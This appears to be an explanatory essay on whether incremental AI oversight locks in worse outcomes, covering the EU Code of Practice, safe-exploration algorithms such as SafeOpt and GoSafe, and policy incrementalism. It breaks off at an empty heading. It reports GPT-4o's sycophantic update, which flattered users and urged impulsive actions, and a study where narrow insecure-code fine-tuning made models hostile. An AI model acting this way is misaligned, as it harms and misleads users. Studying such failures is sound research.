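# Whether cautious, incremental AI oversight locks in worse outcomes than bolder redesign

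## What it means to stay close to what is known to be safe

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as monitoring AI systems in use, detecting risks and failures, and intervening when necessary. Developers oversee their own systems, and regulators oversee the developers. Both are often cautious, changing a little at a time and staying close to what the evidence already shows to be safe.

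The rule protects people from untried arrangements, but it may also keep them from better ones. Suppose a company trains its AI models by a method that works tolerably well. Its engineers suspect that a very different method would produce much safer models, but they can reach it only by building and running intermediate versions that nobody has shown to be safe. A regulator can be in the same position if it has a tolerable law in force and thinks a law that no country has tried would be better. The cautious rule stops both from trying the alternative. The dispute over incremental oversight is about whether that restraint sacrifices more safety than it preserves.

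### The rule and its terms

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues that oversight depends on people recognising when a case calls for reflection or restraint, as well as on checkpoints. A stay-close rule reduces the need for that kind of judgement. It requires every change to remain near a configuration, such as an AI model, a reactor design or a statute, that has already been shown to be safe. The overseer can then compare each new configuration with the old one instead of assessing it from scratch. The known-safe set contains the configurations that evidence so far shows to be safe. A step is a change small enough that people can infer its safety from what they already know, and a jump is a change whose safety they cannot infer this way. How large a step can be therefore depends on what people know. The same change to a bridge design may be a step for an engineer with a reliable theory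 of loads but a jump for someone who has only past bridges to go by.

The European Union's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains a mild version of such a rule. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted one if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, if the new model scores no higher on quick capability benchmarks (negligible and harmless increases aside), and if no known difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards would foreseeably raise the risk materially. If the model meets these conditions for every identified risk, the developer is exempt from some duties, including updating the model's risk report every six months. According to Siméon Campos's talk *The EU Code of Practice*, a company that trains three sizes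 of a model together and demonstrates that one is safe has little extra work to do for the other two, provided they have similar safeguards.

The Code allows a developer to bring an unfamiliar design to market after a full risk assessment, whereas a strict rule of staying close to known-safe models would prohibit it. The Code's test for which models count as known to be safe is also lenient. A developer can use a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared as the standard of comparison, as long as the developer knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That model may never have gone through the assessment that the Code requires for a new design.

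### Two hills and a valley

The usual picture of the problem comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 drew the possible combinations of genes as a landscape, with peaks for high adaptive value and valleys for low (Dietrich and Skipper, *A Shifting Terrain*, 2012). In the version for oversight, each point is a configuration and its height is its safety. The developer stands on the lower of two hills separated by a valley.

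The top of the lower hill is a local optimum, a configuration better than all those near it, though a better one may exist further away. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes the biological counterpart, a genotype that has higher fitness than every genotype one mutation away. The valley is a barrier, a stretch of unsafe or worse configurations between two good regions.

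Suppose seven designs in a row have safety scores of 4, 6, 5, 2, 5, 8 and 9, and a developer can move only to an adjacent design. A developer who starts at 4 and accepts only improvements moves to 6 and stops. The barrier is three designs wide, because 5, 2 and 5 are all below 6. Another developer accepts any design that scores at least 4, the kind of floor that formal algorithms for safe exploration use. This developer can continue to the first 5, so only the design that scores 2 is a barrier. If better testing lets the same developer confirm that a design two places away meets the floor, the developer can skip the 2 and go on to reach 9. Whether a barrier exists therefore depends on the rule for accepting designs and how far ahead testing can assess them, as well as on the designs themselves. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* makes a similar point about laboratory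 searches: the effective structure of the landscape depends on what kinds of moves are possible.

Trials are less dangerous with a backup, meaning a tested way to return to safety if a trial goes wrong. OpenAI needed one in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April, began a full return to the previous version on 28 April, and took about 24 hours to complete it. Returning to the old version could not undo what users had already done on the updated model's advice, so a backup of this kind limits the harm of a bad trial but does not undo it all.

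### Close in design, in behaviour or in law

OpenAI had expected that update to be fairly subtle. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The update changed how the model treated users more than the small size of the engineers' alterations would suggest.

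"Close" can mean at least three things. Two configurations are close in design if they have similar parts and were made by similar methods. They are close in behaviour if they act alike when people use them. They are close in legal or institutional form if they fall in the same legal category, with the same duties and the same officials in charge.

Two AI models can be similar in design without being similar in behaviour, and vice versa. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the ways researchers compare neural networks, the layered mathematical functions on which current AI models rest. Some measures compare the networks' internal activations and others compare their outputs. Networks with different internals can give similar outputs, and networks with seemingly similar internals can give different ones. In the second case, the internals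 must still differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference in outputs.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding. The original model had given none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. No similar misbehaviour appeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but added context in which the user explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Because the questions were chosen to reveal the effect, the percentages do not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The results still show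 that a narrow change in training can have broad effects.

Legal closeness is measured in yet another way, by computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines are not binding on courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Further training on 6,000 short pieces of code uses far less than a third, so it can make a model hostile without changing the modifier's legal position. Conversely, a company could use enough computing power to acquire new duties and end up with a model that behaves much as it did before.

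A rule that keeps AI systems close to what is known to be safe gives assurance only as far as its measure of distance tracks harm. The EU Code combines risk scenarios, benchmark scores and design, and calls for a safety margin to cover what developers do not know. A threshold in computing power is far easier to apply, but it cannot reveal a change like the one Betley and colleagues made.

### An inferior end point is not yet lock-in

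Critics of incremental change often conflate the claim that small steps lead to an inferior arrangement with the claim that people cannot leave it later. Only the second is about lock-in, which means that an inferior arrangement has become very difficult or impossible to leave.

Recent writing on AI distinguishes path dependence from lock-in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "path dependence" for the way history shapes later choices and "lock-in" for the processes that make a choice hard to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as the stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice makes the alternatives effectively unavailable.

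Sweden's change of driving side shows that a country can be unable to leave an arrangement by small steps without being locked into it. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left while all their neighbours drove on the right. They could not switch gradually, because having some drivers keep left and others keep right is more dangerous than either arrangement. Instead, after a four-year education programme, the whole country switched at once. On 3 September 1967, with non-essential traffic off the roads, the remaining vehicles stopped at 04:50, crossed to the other side, and drove on at 05:00. Accidents fell at first but had returned to their earlier level by 1969. The switch had been getting harder as the number of cars grew, however. That number had tripled to 1.5 million by the time parliament decided, and forecasts put it at 2.8 million by 1975.

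EH.Net's article *Path Dependence* credits the economic historian Paul David with naming three conditions that make a system harder to change over time: its parts depend on one another, a shared technique becomes more valuable as more people use it, and investment is hard to reverse. Railway gauge meets all three. New lines nearly always used the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another, and operators of established lines were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did.

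Success can also make an approach harder to leave. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that AI tools which speed up research within existing frameworks make those frameworks more productive, so abandoning them means giving up more. The same reasoning would apply to a safety method that developers keep refining. This isn't entirely bad, since developers would be staying with the method partly because it had improved.

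The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, set a demanding test for calling any of this an error. Their example is the contest between the videotape formats VHS and Beta, though they deny that VHS was inferior. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary and did no harm. If Beta later proved better but nobody could have known it at the time, the outcome was regrettable but not an avoidable mistake. There is a remediable error only if people knew enough to choose better and failed to, or if the benefit of switching now would exceed the cost and they still do not switch. They hold that where the cost of arranging a switch exceeds the benefit, no feasible better alternative exists. They think path dependence is easy to find, but inefficiency resulting from it is very hard to establish.

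They argue partly that losses give people a reason to look for better arrangements. That argument is weaker under a strict rule of staying close to what is known to be safe, because someone who sees a better arrangement may not be allowed to try it. Their accounting of costs and benefits still applies. So does their concession that a feasible improvement may have existed in the past even if none exists today, which means the timing of a jump also matters.

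### When the rule does harm

For a stay-close rule to leave people worse off than a bolder policy would, four things have to be true at once:

- A better region exists.
- A barrier separates it from the present one.
- No safe route leads around the barrier.
- The cost of crossing is less than the gain.

Searchers often only suspect that a better region exists. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* notes that they typically know only a tiny fraction of their landscape. It also cites a computer simulation in which nearly a third of the improved variants lay beyond worse ones, so most of the improvements there involved no barrier.

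A walker blocked by a barrier in one direction may find a way around it, because real configurations differ in many respects. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports such detours in a study that varied four amino acids, counting only routes on which every mutation is an improvement. Other systems are likely to have landscapes of a different shape, according to the paper. Even within one landscape, the starting point matters a great deal. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* examined 15,673 variants of a short stretch of DNA to which a gene-silencing protein binds. Always-upward routes led to some high peaks from only one variant, and to another peak from 8,231 of them, more than half. These findings about molecules make it plausible that detours exist elsewhere, but whether one exists for a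 particular AI system or law needs its own evidence.

The comparison of cost and gain can be put as an inequality. Let *G* be the gain if the better region is there, including the harm that the present arrangement would otherwise go on doing, and let *q* be the probability that it is there. Let *C* be the cost of changing over, *p* the probability of an accident on the way, and *H* the harm from such an accident that no backup would prevent. In expectation a jump is worth making when

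*qG* > *C* + *pH*.

A good backup lowers *H*. A mild stay-close rule like the EU Code's adds to *C* by requiring extra assessment. Lock-in happens when *C* grows so large that the inequality fails for any believable *G*. If an accident could be catastrophic and irreversible, *H* may be so large that even a small *p* rules out the jump, however poor the present arrangement is.

If any of the four conditions fails, the rule either does no harm or only slows people down in reaching an outcome they can still reach by small steps. Many fields offer evidence about these conditions. Mathematicians can work out the answer for search algorithms that may try only what they can prove safe. Public budgets provide evidence from politics, where the theory of incrementalism (policy made by small changes and corrected by experience) competes with that of punctuated equilibrium (long stability broken by rare,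 large changes). Medical devices, reactors, airliners and programming languages add decades of engineering practice. In AI, the evidence comes from the training of models, from legislation, and from proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

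## Optimization algorithms that may test only what they can prove safe

Engineers who tune robots and medical devices often follow the strictest form of the stay-close rule. A bad setting can break a machine or hurt a patient, so they want a search method that tries only settings it can prove safe in advance. These methods rest on stated assumptions, so mathematicians can prove where they end up. Such a search finds the best design on the hill where it starts. To reach another hill, it needs a working backup or evidence from elsewhere.

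### How SafeOpt decides what it may test

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that a lot of later work builds on. They applied it to recommending films, where the aim was to never suggest one the viewer would strongly dislike, and to choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern could cause pain.

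SafeOpt works with four ingredients:

1. A known-safe set that contains at least one design at the start.
2. Confidence bounds on every design's safety margin, which is the amount by which its performance exceeds a fixed floor. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar designs tend to give similar results, turns the noisy test results so far into a lower and an upper bound for each design, tested or not.
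3. A limit *L* on how fast the margin can change. Moving a distance *d* away from a design cannot change the margin by more than *L* times *d*.
4. A rule for certifying new designs. If ℓ(*x*) is the lower bound on the margin of a design *x* already in the known-safe set, a new design *x′* joins the set when

ℓ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ 0.

The rule starts with the lowest plausible margin for the old design and assumes that the margin falls at the fastest possible rate all the way to the new one. If the margin is still above zero there, the new design must be safe.

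SafeOpt then picks its next test from two kinds of candidates in the known-safe set. Some might be the best design, and others lie near the set's edge and might, after a good result, let it certify more designs as safe. It tests the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds. The known-safe set never shrinks, and the search can stop once every candidate's gap is smaller than a tolerance the user sets.

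In the 2015 version, a single function measures both reward and safety. The algorithm searches for the therapy with the greatest benefit, and no therapy it tries may have a benefit below the safety floor. Later versions maximise a reward, such as a robot's speed, subject to separate safety limits. The single-function version matches AI oversight more closely, because the overseer wants more safety than the required minimum. The penalties that keep a language model near its reference model during training rest on the same intuition as these algorithms, but come without a proof of safety.

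### A search that stops halfway

Suppose designs lie along a line from 1 to 9, *L* is 1, and tests are exact. Near the start, the margin is 1.5 minus the distance from design 2. It is negative between 3.5 and 6, then rises steadily to 3 at design 9. The developer knows only that design 1 is safe.

| Design tested | Margin found | Certified range now extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
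| 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The certified range never extends past design 3.5. Testing design 3 shows a margin of 0.5, which again certifies designs up to 3.5. Design 3.5 has a margin of zero, so testing it certifies nothing new. The best margin within reach is 1.5, at design 2, while the best available is 3, at design 9.

A different *L* would not help. If the developer overestimates it at 2, each test certifies half as much, and the search moves slowly towards 3.5 but never passes it. If the developer underestimates it at 0.5, a test at design 2 certifies everything up to 5, including some unsafe designs. Measurement error shrinks the range the developer can certify. If tests can be wrong by 0.1, the range ends at 3.4. If they can be wrong by 0.5, the developer can never certify anything beyond design 1.

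By construction, the rule permits only steps, not jumps, so it cannot carry a search over a barrier in any landscape of this kind. When a test certifies a design at distance *d*, the same calculation certifies every closer design. As long as *L* is correct, all of those designs are safe, so no barrier lies between the tested design and the one at distance *d*.

Sui and colleagues proved a theorem that assumes the limit *L* holds, the function is reasonably regular, the noise is bounded and the starting designs are safe. Under these assumptions, with a probability the user can set as close to 1 as desired, every test is safe, and after a finite number of tests the algorithm identifies a design within a tolerance ε of the best in the *reachable* safe set. That set contains the designs that repeated certification could eventually cover from the starting point. Halving ε at least quadruples the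 number of tests the theorem requires.

The theorem does not cover designs outside the reachable set, and a cleverer choice of tests would not change this. Sui and colleagues point out that an algorithm that can learn the function only to within ε can never prove that a design outside this set is safe. They conclude that no safe algorithm can guarantee finding the global optimum, so they measure SafeOpt against the reachable optimum instead.

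A later paper, *GoSafeOpt* by Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), expresses the same limit in terms of time. According to one of its propositions, SafeOpt can discover the best safe design later if and only if it could already have discovered it at the outset. All the evidence the search gathers improves its knowledge of the region where it began, and the choice of starting point determines that region.

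This makes the first accepted design more important to oversight than it may seem. A regulator who certifies whatever happens to be on the market, and then allows only certified steps, also limits which designs the developer can reach later. How limiting this is depends on how safety varies across the possible designs. If the margin in the example had stayed above zero between 3.5 and 6, the same rule would have led the developer to design 9.

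### Crossing a barrier with a backup

SafeOpt picks a design and learns after the trial whether the design was safe. But a robot's trial takes time, and a bad controller can run for a while before the robot becomes unsafe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that time to intervene. Its algorithm runs a controller that may be unsafe, monitors the robot, and switches to a backup controller already proven safe if the robot gets too close to an unsafe state.

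GoSafe begins with ordinary SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position. When that yields nothing more, it runs controllers from other starting positions, still using only combinations it can certify, to learn which states the robot can recover from and which controller to use in each. It then searches globally, trying controllers far from any it has certified. If a run reaches the border of the recoverable states, a backup controller takes over and the algorithm marks the attempted controller as failed. If the run finishes without the backup, the controller joins the known-safe set, and the local search resumes around it.

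The order matters because, as Baumann and colleagues explain, an algorithm with few recoverable states on record would have to interrupt a great many of its global trials. An interruption shows only that the algorithm could not guarantee a recovery at that moment, so it tries the controller again once it has learned to recover from more states.

Mapping recoverable states becomes impractical when a system has more than about three state variables, such as positions and speeds. Sukhija and colleagues removed that stage by getting the information from ordinary safe runs. If a controller completes a safe run, continuing with that controller from any state along the way must also be safe. GoSafeOpt therefore records every state visited on a safe run, together with the controller used.

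During a risky trial, the algorithm compares the robot's present state with these records at each reading. It lets the trial continue only if some recorded controller has a lower bound on its safety margin of at least

*L* × (distance to the recorded state + Ξ),

where *L* now limits how fast the margin changes with the robot's state, and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move before the next reading. Suppose the lower bound is 1, *L* is 1 and Ξ is 0.2. The robot may then stray up to 0.8 from the recorded state before a backup takes over. The allowance for Ξ ensures that the switch comes while recovery is still possible.

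GoSafeOpt finds the global optimum, to within the chosen tolerance and with high probability, if it can find a suitable controller outside the known-safe set. That controller's whole run must stay close enough to recorded states that no backup takes over, and the optimum must be reachable from it by ordinary certified steps. GoSafe has a similar condition, that the run of the optimal controller itself never touches the border of the states that the algorithm can learn to recover from.

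Sukhija and colleagues think the condition often holds in practice, because good controllers tend to pass through much the same states as other safe ones. The new controller's settings may be far from any that the engineers have certified, but the robot's familiar behaviour while it runs makes up for that distance. In the line of nine designs, a backup might let the developer try design 7, but only if running that design produces warning signs before it does harm. The developer cannot tell from the margins alone whether it would.

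The proof also covers only limits that apply at each moment, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and not limits on the total harm over a trial. The harm before the backup takes over and the harm afterward could each be within such a limit but together exceed it. Much of the harm from a language model may be cumulative, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

### Trials on a pendulum and a robot arm

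Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm carrying a pole that the controller must keep upright. They tuned two of the controller's settings and counted a trial as safe if the angles of the pole and the arm both stayed below 90 degrees. The algorithm spent 20 trials on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 more on mapping recoverable states before it began to search globally. The pole never dropped in any of the trials, though the backup cut most of the global ones short. Eventually a global trial succeeded and revealed a second safe region, where the algorithm found a controller with a slightly better reward than the best in the first.

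For comparison, Baumann and colleagues ran an algorithm without a guard, expected improvement with constraints (EIC), which steers away from settings that seem likely to fail but does not rule them out. EIC found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The speeds are not quite comparable, because the researchers had EIC assume a smoother landscape so that it would explore faster. Even so, EIC would be the sensible choice for a sturdy pendulum that an engineer can set upright again, but the researchers note that so many failures would severely damage a fragile machine.

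The experiments with GoSafeOpt, which used a robot arm with seven joints, make a stronger case for crossing. In a simulated task, the arm had to reach a given position as quickly as possible. The researchers checked every combination of two settings on a grid and found that the safe settings formed separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller, which was already close to the best in its region. GoSafeOpt crossed to the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid.

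On average, 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's trials in this task were safe, compared with 100 per cent of SafeOpt's. GoSafeOpt's unsafe trials, about four in 4,000, all happened during the local search, not during the guarded jumps. The researchers suggest that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the second region. If they are right, the jump itself was safe, but local search was riskier in the second region than in the first.

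In a harder simulated task, the arm had to follow a path quickly without straying from it. Sukhija and colleagues tuned four settings and compared three methods over 20 runs. GoSafeOpt did considerably better than a version of SafeOpt built for larger problems, and neither had an unsafe trial. EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but had more than fifteen unsafe trials on average.

The researchers then used a real arm, which had to follow a path past a wall without hitting it. In three runs of 50 trials, both GoSafeOpt and the SafeOpt variant kept the arm safe throughout, and GoSafeOpt found the better controller. In two of the three directions, it chose the highest stiffness the search allowed, 20 per cent above the manufacturer's reference setting. But the researchers could not show that the arm's safe settings formed separate regions, so GoSafeOpt may have jumped to settings that small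 steps would also have reached with more trials.

A small simulation in the same paper shows that global search can fail if it starts too early. The system had one setting to tune and two separate safe regions, and the algorithm started in the worse one. It reached the better region sooner with five local trials before each round of global search than with ten. With one local trial followed by ten global ones, it got stuck at a poor setting. The cautious local trials and the bolder global ones compete for a fixed budget, but global search also needs enough local trials to supply the backups it falls back on.

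### Where the guarantees stop

All these theorems depend on confidence bounds that are wide enough to contain the truth. In the 2015 theorem, the bounds lie √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, with

β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ).

Here *t* counts the tests, δ is the accepted probability of failure, *B* limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and γ measures how much information the tests could yield. After ten tests, with δ at 0.1 and γ at only 1, each bound would be more than 170 standard deviations from the estimate, and the search would hardly move. Later formulas give far tighter bounds, but they still need a value for *B*, which is hard to know for a real machine.

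Experimenters therefore tend to choose a constant. Sukhija and colleagues used 3 or 4 standard deviations, after consulting a simulator and making careful trials on the arm. Baumann and colleagues also fixed the width in advance. The safety theorem then covers the experiment only if the constant is large enough. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are crucial to the guarantees and hard to verify in practice. They add that wider bounds could have prevented the unsafe trials in the simulated task but would have slowed the search.

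Other shortcuts weaken the guarantee of finding the global optimum. To save time, GoSafeOpt can check the robot's state against only some of its recorded backups. With well-chosen thresholds this keeps the trials safe, but the algorithm may interrupt a controller that would have led to the optimum. Limiting the number of trials has a similar effect. The experiments on the arm used both shortcuts, so their good results are evidence of how the method performs in practice but do not confirm the theorem.

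The standard assumptions about noise are another weak point. Most of these algorithms assume that measurement errors follow the same distribution everywhere and that very large errors are extremely rare. According to Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, these assumptions are false for network delays and for radar and laser sensors, among others. They instead draw many samples from a model of the noise and use the largest as the bound. With one quantity to measure, 459 samples are enough for 99 per cent confidence that at most one error in a hundred will exceed the bound. The method requires a trustworthy model of the noise, and the algorithm still converges only to the reachable optimum.

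A regulator who adopts a stay-close rule for AI makes the same kind of assumption with less evidence. Robot engineers can at least measure the distance between settings and estimate how fast a margin changes. Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training can have broad effects, which suggests that a believable *L* for language models could be so large that testing one model certifies almost nothing about its neighbours.

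### What has changed since 2025

Recent work has made safe search more practical and described its limit more exactly. Earlier methods usually assume that engineers can return the system to its starting state after each trial, which is often impossible for a drone or a racing car in use. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their algorithm follows only plans that would be safe under every model of the system consistent with the data, and that could always bring the system back to a known-safe region. Within those limits, it steers the system toward states where new data should be most informative. They prove that it gets close to the best performance in finite time.

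The proof covers only safe policies connected to those the algorithm already knows. The full set of safe policies is generally disconnected, and Prajapat and colleagues state that "we cannot hope to discover disconnected safe policies", because that would require running policies that might be unsafe. GoSafe is consistent with this, since it does run such policies and relies on being able to interrupt them.

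In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) asked how large the known-safe region can become. A better model of the system lets the algorithm certify a larger region, which supplies data to improve the model further. They prove that this continues until neither the model nor the region can improve the other. The certified region may still be smaller than the truly safe one at that point, because some uncertainty remains about what lies outside it. If the truly safe region is in separate pieces, the search will probably stay in the piece where it began, and exploring another would require starting again inside it.

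Evidence from elsewhere can provide such a start. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) studied how to tune the antennas of a mobile network, where testing one setting can take a day. Before the search begins, their method finds another antenna that has responded similarly to changes in a different setting and borrows ten of its data points. In one example, the borrowed data gave the algorithm three separate safe regions, all of which it could explore. The algorithm certifies each design by its own lower confidence bound, not by its distance from a tested neighbour, so an unsafe stretch between regions need not stop it.

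In 15 simulated networks, the method found the best antenna tilt about seven trials sooner than a standard version of SafeOpt, which could save a week on a live network. The advantage was small for the width of the antenna's beam. When the researchers borrowed from the least similar antennas, the method did about as well as SafeOpt without borrowing. They have not tried the method on a real network, and they leave a safeguard against misleading similarities to future work. The idea would apply to AI if developers or regulators could use others' experience with a very different design to judge it before trying it themselves. They would have to show that the other case was similar in the ways that matter for safety.

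### How sure a developer must be before jumping

If borrowed evidence or a backup makes a jump possible, someone still has to decide whether it is worth making. The inequality given earlier, *qG* > *C* + *pH*, simplifies when there are only two outcomes, so that a jump which does not bring the gain *G* causes the loss *H*. Then *p* is 1 − *q*. If *C* also includes the cost of probing beforehand, the jump pays on average when

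*qG* > (1 − *q*)*H* + *C*,

which rearranges to

*q* > (*H* + *C*) / (*G* + *H*).

*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) gives the same threshold for a search algorithm that must decide whether to leave its current region.

With a gain of 10, a loss of 10 and a cost of 1, the developer needs to be more than 55 per cent sure. If the loss is 1,000, the required confidence rises to about 99.1 per cent. If the cost of probing equals the gain, no amount of confidence is enough. The argument between cautious and bold overseers is hard to settle by looking at the prospective gain because, with a loss of 1,000, doubling the gain from 10 to 20 lowers the required confidence only from 99.1 to 98.1 per cent.

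A backup changes the threshold much more. Suppose it works 99 times in 100 and a rescued trial loses only 1. The expected loss from a wrong jump falls from 1,000 to about 11, and the developer needs to be only 57 per cent sure. If the backup works 9 times in 10, the expected loss is about 101 and the threshold is 92 per cent. A developer who wants permission for a bold redesign may therefore gain more by improving the backup than by strengthening the case for the redesign. But if a wrong jump could cause irreversible harm before anyone noticed, no backup is possible and the original 99.1 per cent applies. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in an untried design.

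The threshold counts a wrong jump as a single loss and leaves out what the developer would learn from it. It also compares jumping only with staying put, though the developer may be able to wait and gather more evidence. Both omissions matter most when the present arrangement is tolerable and the decision can wait.

Shu also compared cautious and bold searches on 270 artificial landscapes, each with 101 possible designs. Each of seven search methods ran 35 times on each landscape, with 45 moves per run. A method that made only local improvements found the best design in about 21 per cent of runs. A "reckless" method, which leapt to another region whenever it stopped making progress, found it in 93 per cent. A "gated" method, which leapt only when a noisy probe of the other region looked promising, reached the right region in 93 per cent of runs but found the exact best design in 29 per cent.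 It found the best design in 12 per cent of runs with the least reliable probes and 51 per cent with the most reliable.

The scoring favours recklessness because it does not penalize harm done during the search. Shu rates each run by the best design it found and counts crossings without penalizing them, so a search could pass through a disastrous design without lowering its score. In landscapes where the starting region already contained the best design, crossing was supposed to be unnecessary or harmful, yet the reckless method succeeded in 99 per cent of runs because it kept credit for the best design it had seen. The landscapes are also small, with only 101 designs each. Picking 45 at random, with repeats allowed, would hit the best one about 36 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate that Shu reports for random search.

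Shu's averages can be roughly corrected for the harm done by crossings. The local method's final design fell short of the best by 3.19 on average, the gated method's by 0.59 and the reckless method's by 0.12. The gated method crossed 2.9 times per run and the reckless method 7.5 times. If each crossing did harm equal to more than about 0.1 on the same scale, the gated method would do better than the reckless one, not counting its probes. The reckless method would do worse than the local method above about 0.4 per crossing, and the gated method would do worse than the local method above about 0.9.

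## Small steps and sudden shifts in public budgets

Public officials have no equivalent of the limit *L* that lets SafeOpt certify a new design, because nobody can state how quickly a pension system or a police service gets worse as it moves away from its present form. The classic argument for small steps in government starts from this ignorance. Political scientists have since compared that argument with long records of public spending, which show many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. Some conclude that a government's resistance to change makes its rare changes so large.

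### Lindblom's case for incrementalism

In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. In principle, the administrator could rank every relevant value by importance, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, rate every possible outcome against those values, and work out which possible policy does best. Lindblom called this the root method and thought that nobody has the time or information to follow it on a complex problem. In what he called the branch method, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, watch what happens and return to the problem later.

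Part of his defence is that officials have learned from earlier steps what similar ones are likely to do, so they need not predict the effects of an arrangement unlike any they have seen. They can check each prediction before taking the next step and correct a mistake sooner than if changes were large and far apart.

Small steps also make it easier for people who want different things to agree on a policy. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals in Congress supported extending it because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, and conservatives because they hoped unions would then demand less from private pension plans. The root method would have required them to agree on the policy's purpose first.

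An official who compares only a few policies will overlook some of their consequences. According to Pal's *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom's answer was that every important interest has a watchdog. A group that suffers from a policy will complain, and officials can respond in the next round. This works only if the group can recognise the harm, which is harder when it is slow or hidden, and has enough influence to get a hearing.

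Lindblom admitted that his method can leave officials with a worse policy simply because the chain of past steps does not lead to an excellent one. He expected either method to produce plenty of foolish policies, but thought officials who took small steps would discover their mistakes sooner.

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small steps are enough only if present policies give broadly satisfactory results and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Officials facing a new problem have no relevant past steps to learn from, and a slight improvement to a very bad policy still leaves a bad policy in place.

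In a 1979 restatement of incrementalism, Lindblom replied to critics that small steps need not mean slow change. Each step arouses little opposition, so officials can take them often, and a quick series can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large reform. Ten annual increases of 5 per cent compound to 63 per cent, more than a single increase of 50 per cent that takes ten years to pass. He put much of the blame for slow progress in the United States on the number of people who can veto even a small change. His reply answers the objection that incrementalism is slow, but it does not help where small steps cannot cross a barrier, as when Sweden moved its traffic to the other side of the road.

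Incrementalism also does not account for inaction. According to *Lindblom's lament*, Lindblom spent a career arguing against wholesale redesign and very little time on the possibility that officials would do nothing. Incrementalism implies at least some change, but research on political institutions and human psychology has found strong reasons why people keep what they have.

### Gaus on a sure gain and an uncertain ideal

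The philosopher Gerald Gaus extended the argument to whole societies in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He also used a landscape, in which height represents justice and distance represents how much two social arrangements differ. People can judge nearby arrangements fairly well because the institutions resemble their own. Their judgement gets worse with distance, so if the most just society is far away, it is also the one they know least about. There may also be a barrier on the way to it.

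A society in this position faces what Gaus called The Choice. It can pursue "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" (quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017) or an ideal that is much less certain.

The inequality given earlier, *qG* > *C* + *pH*, accounts for this if *C* includes the local improvement that a society gives up by jumping. Suppose the ideal would be worth 10 and has a 25 per cent chance of being what people hope, while a nearby reform would reliably bring 3. The jump has an expected gain of 2.5, so the reform is better even if crossing has no costs or dangers. At a 40 per cent chance, the expected gain is 4, and the jump is better if the costs and dangers of crossing total less than 1.

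Gaus thought that people with different outlooks could, up to a point, see further together than any of them could alone, but that they would also disagree more about what they were looking for. He also thought that as a society got closer to its supposed ideal, its members would learn things that changed their idea of it.

Some of Gaus's critics reply that The Choice comes up less often than he suggests. A nearby reform can also be a move towards the ideal, and people who try to remedy a local injustice may work out what a just society would look like in the process. The critics are right about cases where every step towards the ideal is an improvement. Gaus's argument relies only on cases where things must get worse before they get better, and it does not settle the factual question of how common those are.

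### What incremental budgets should look like

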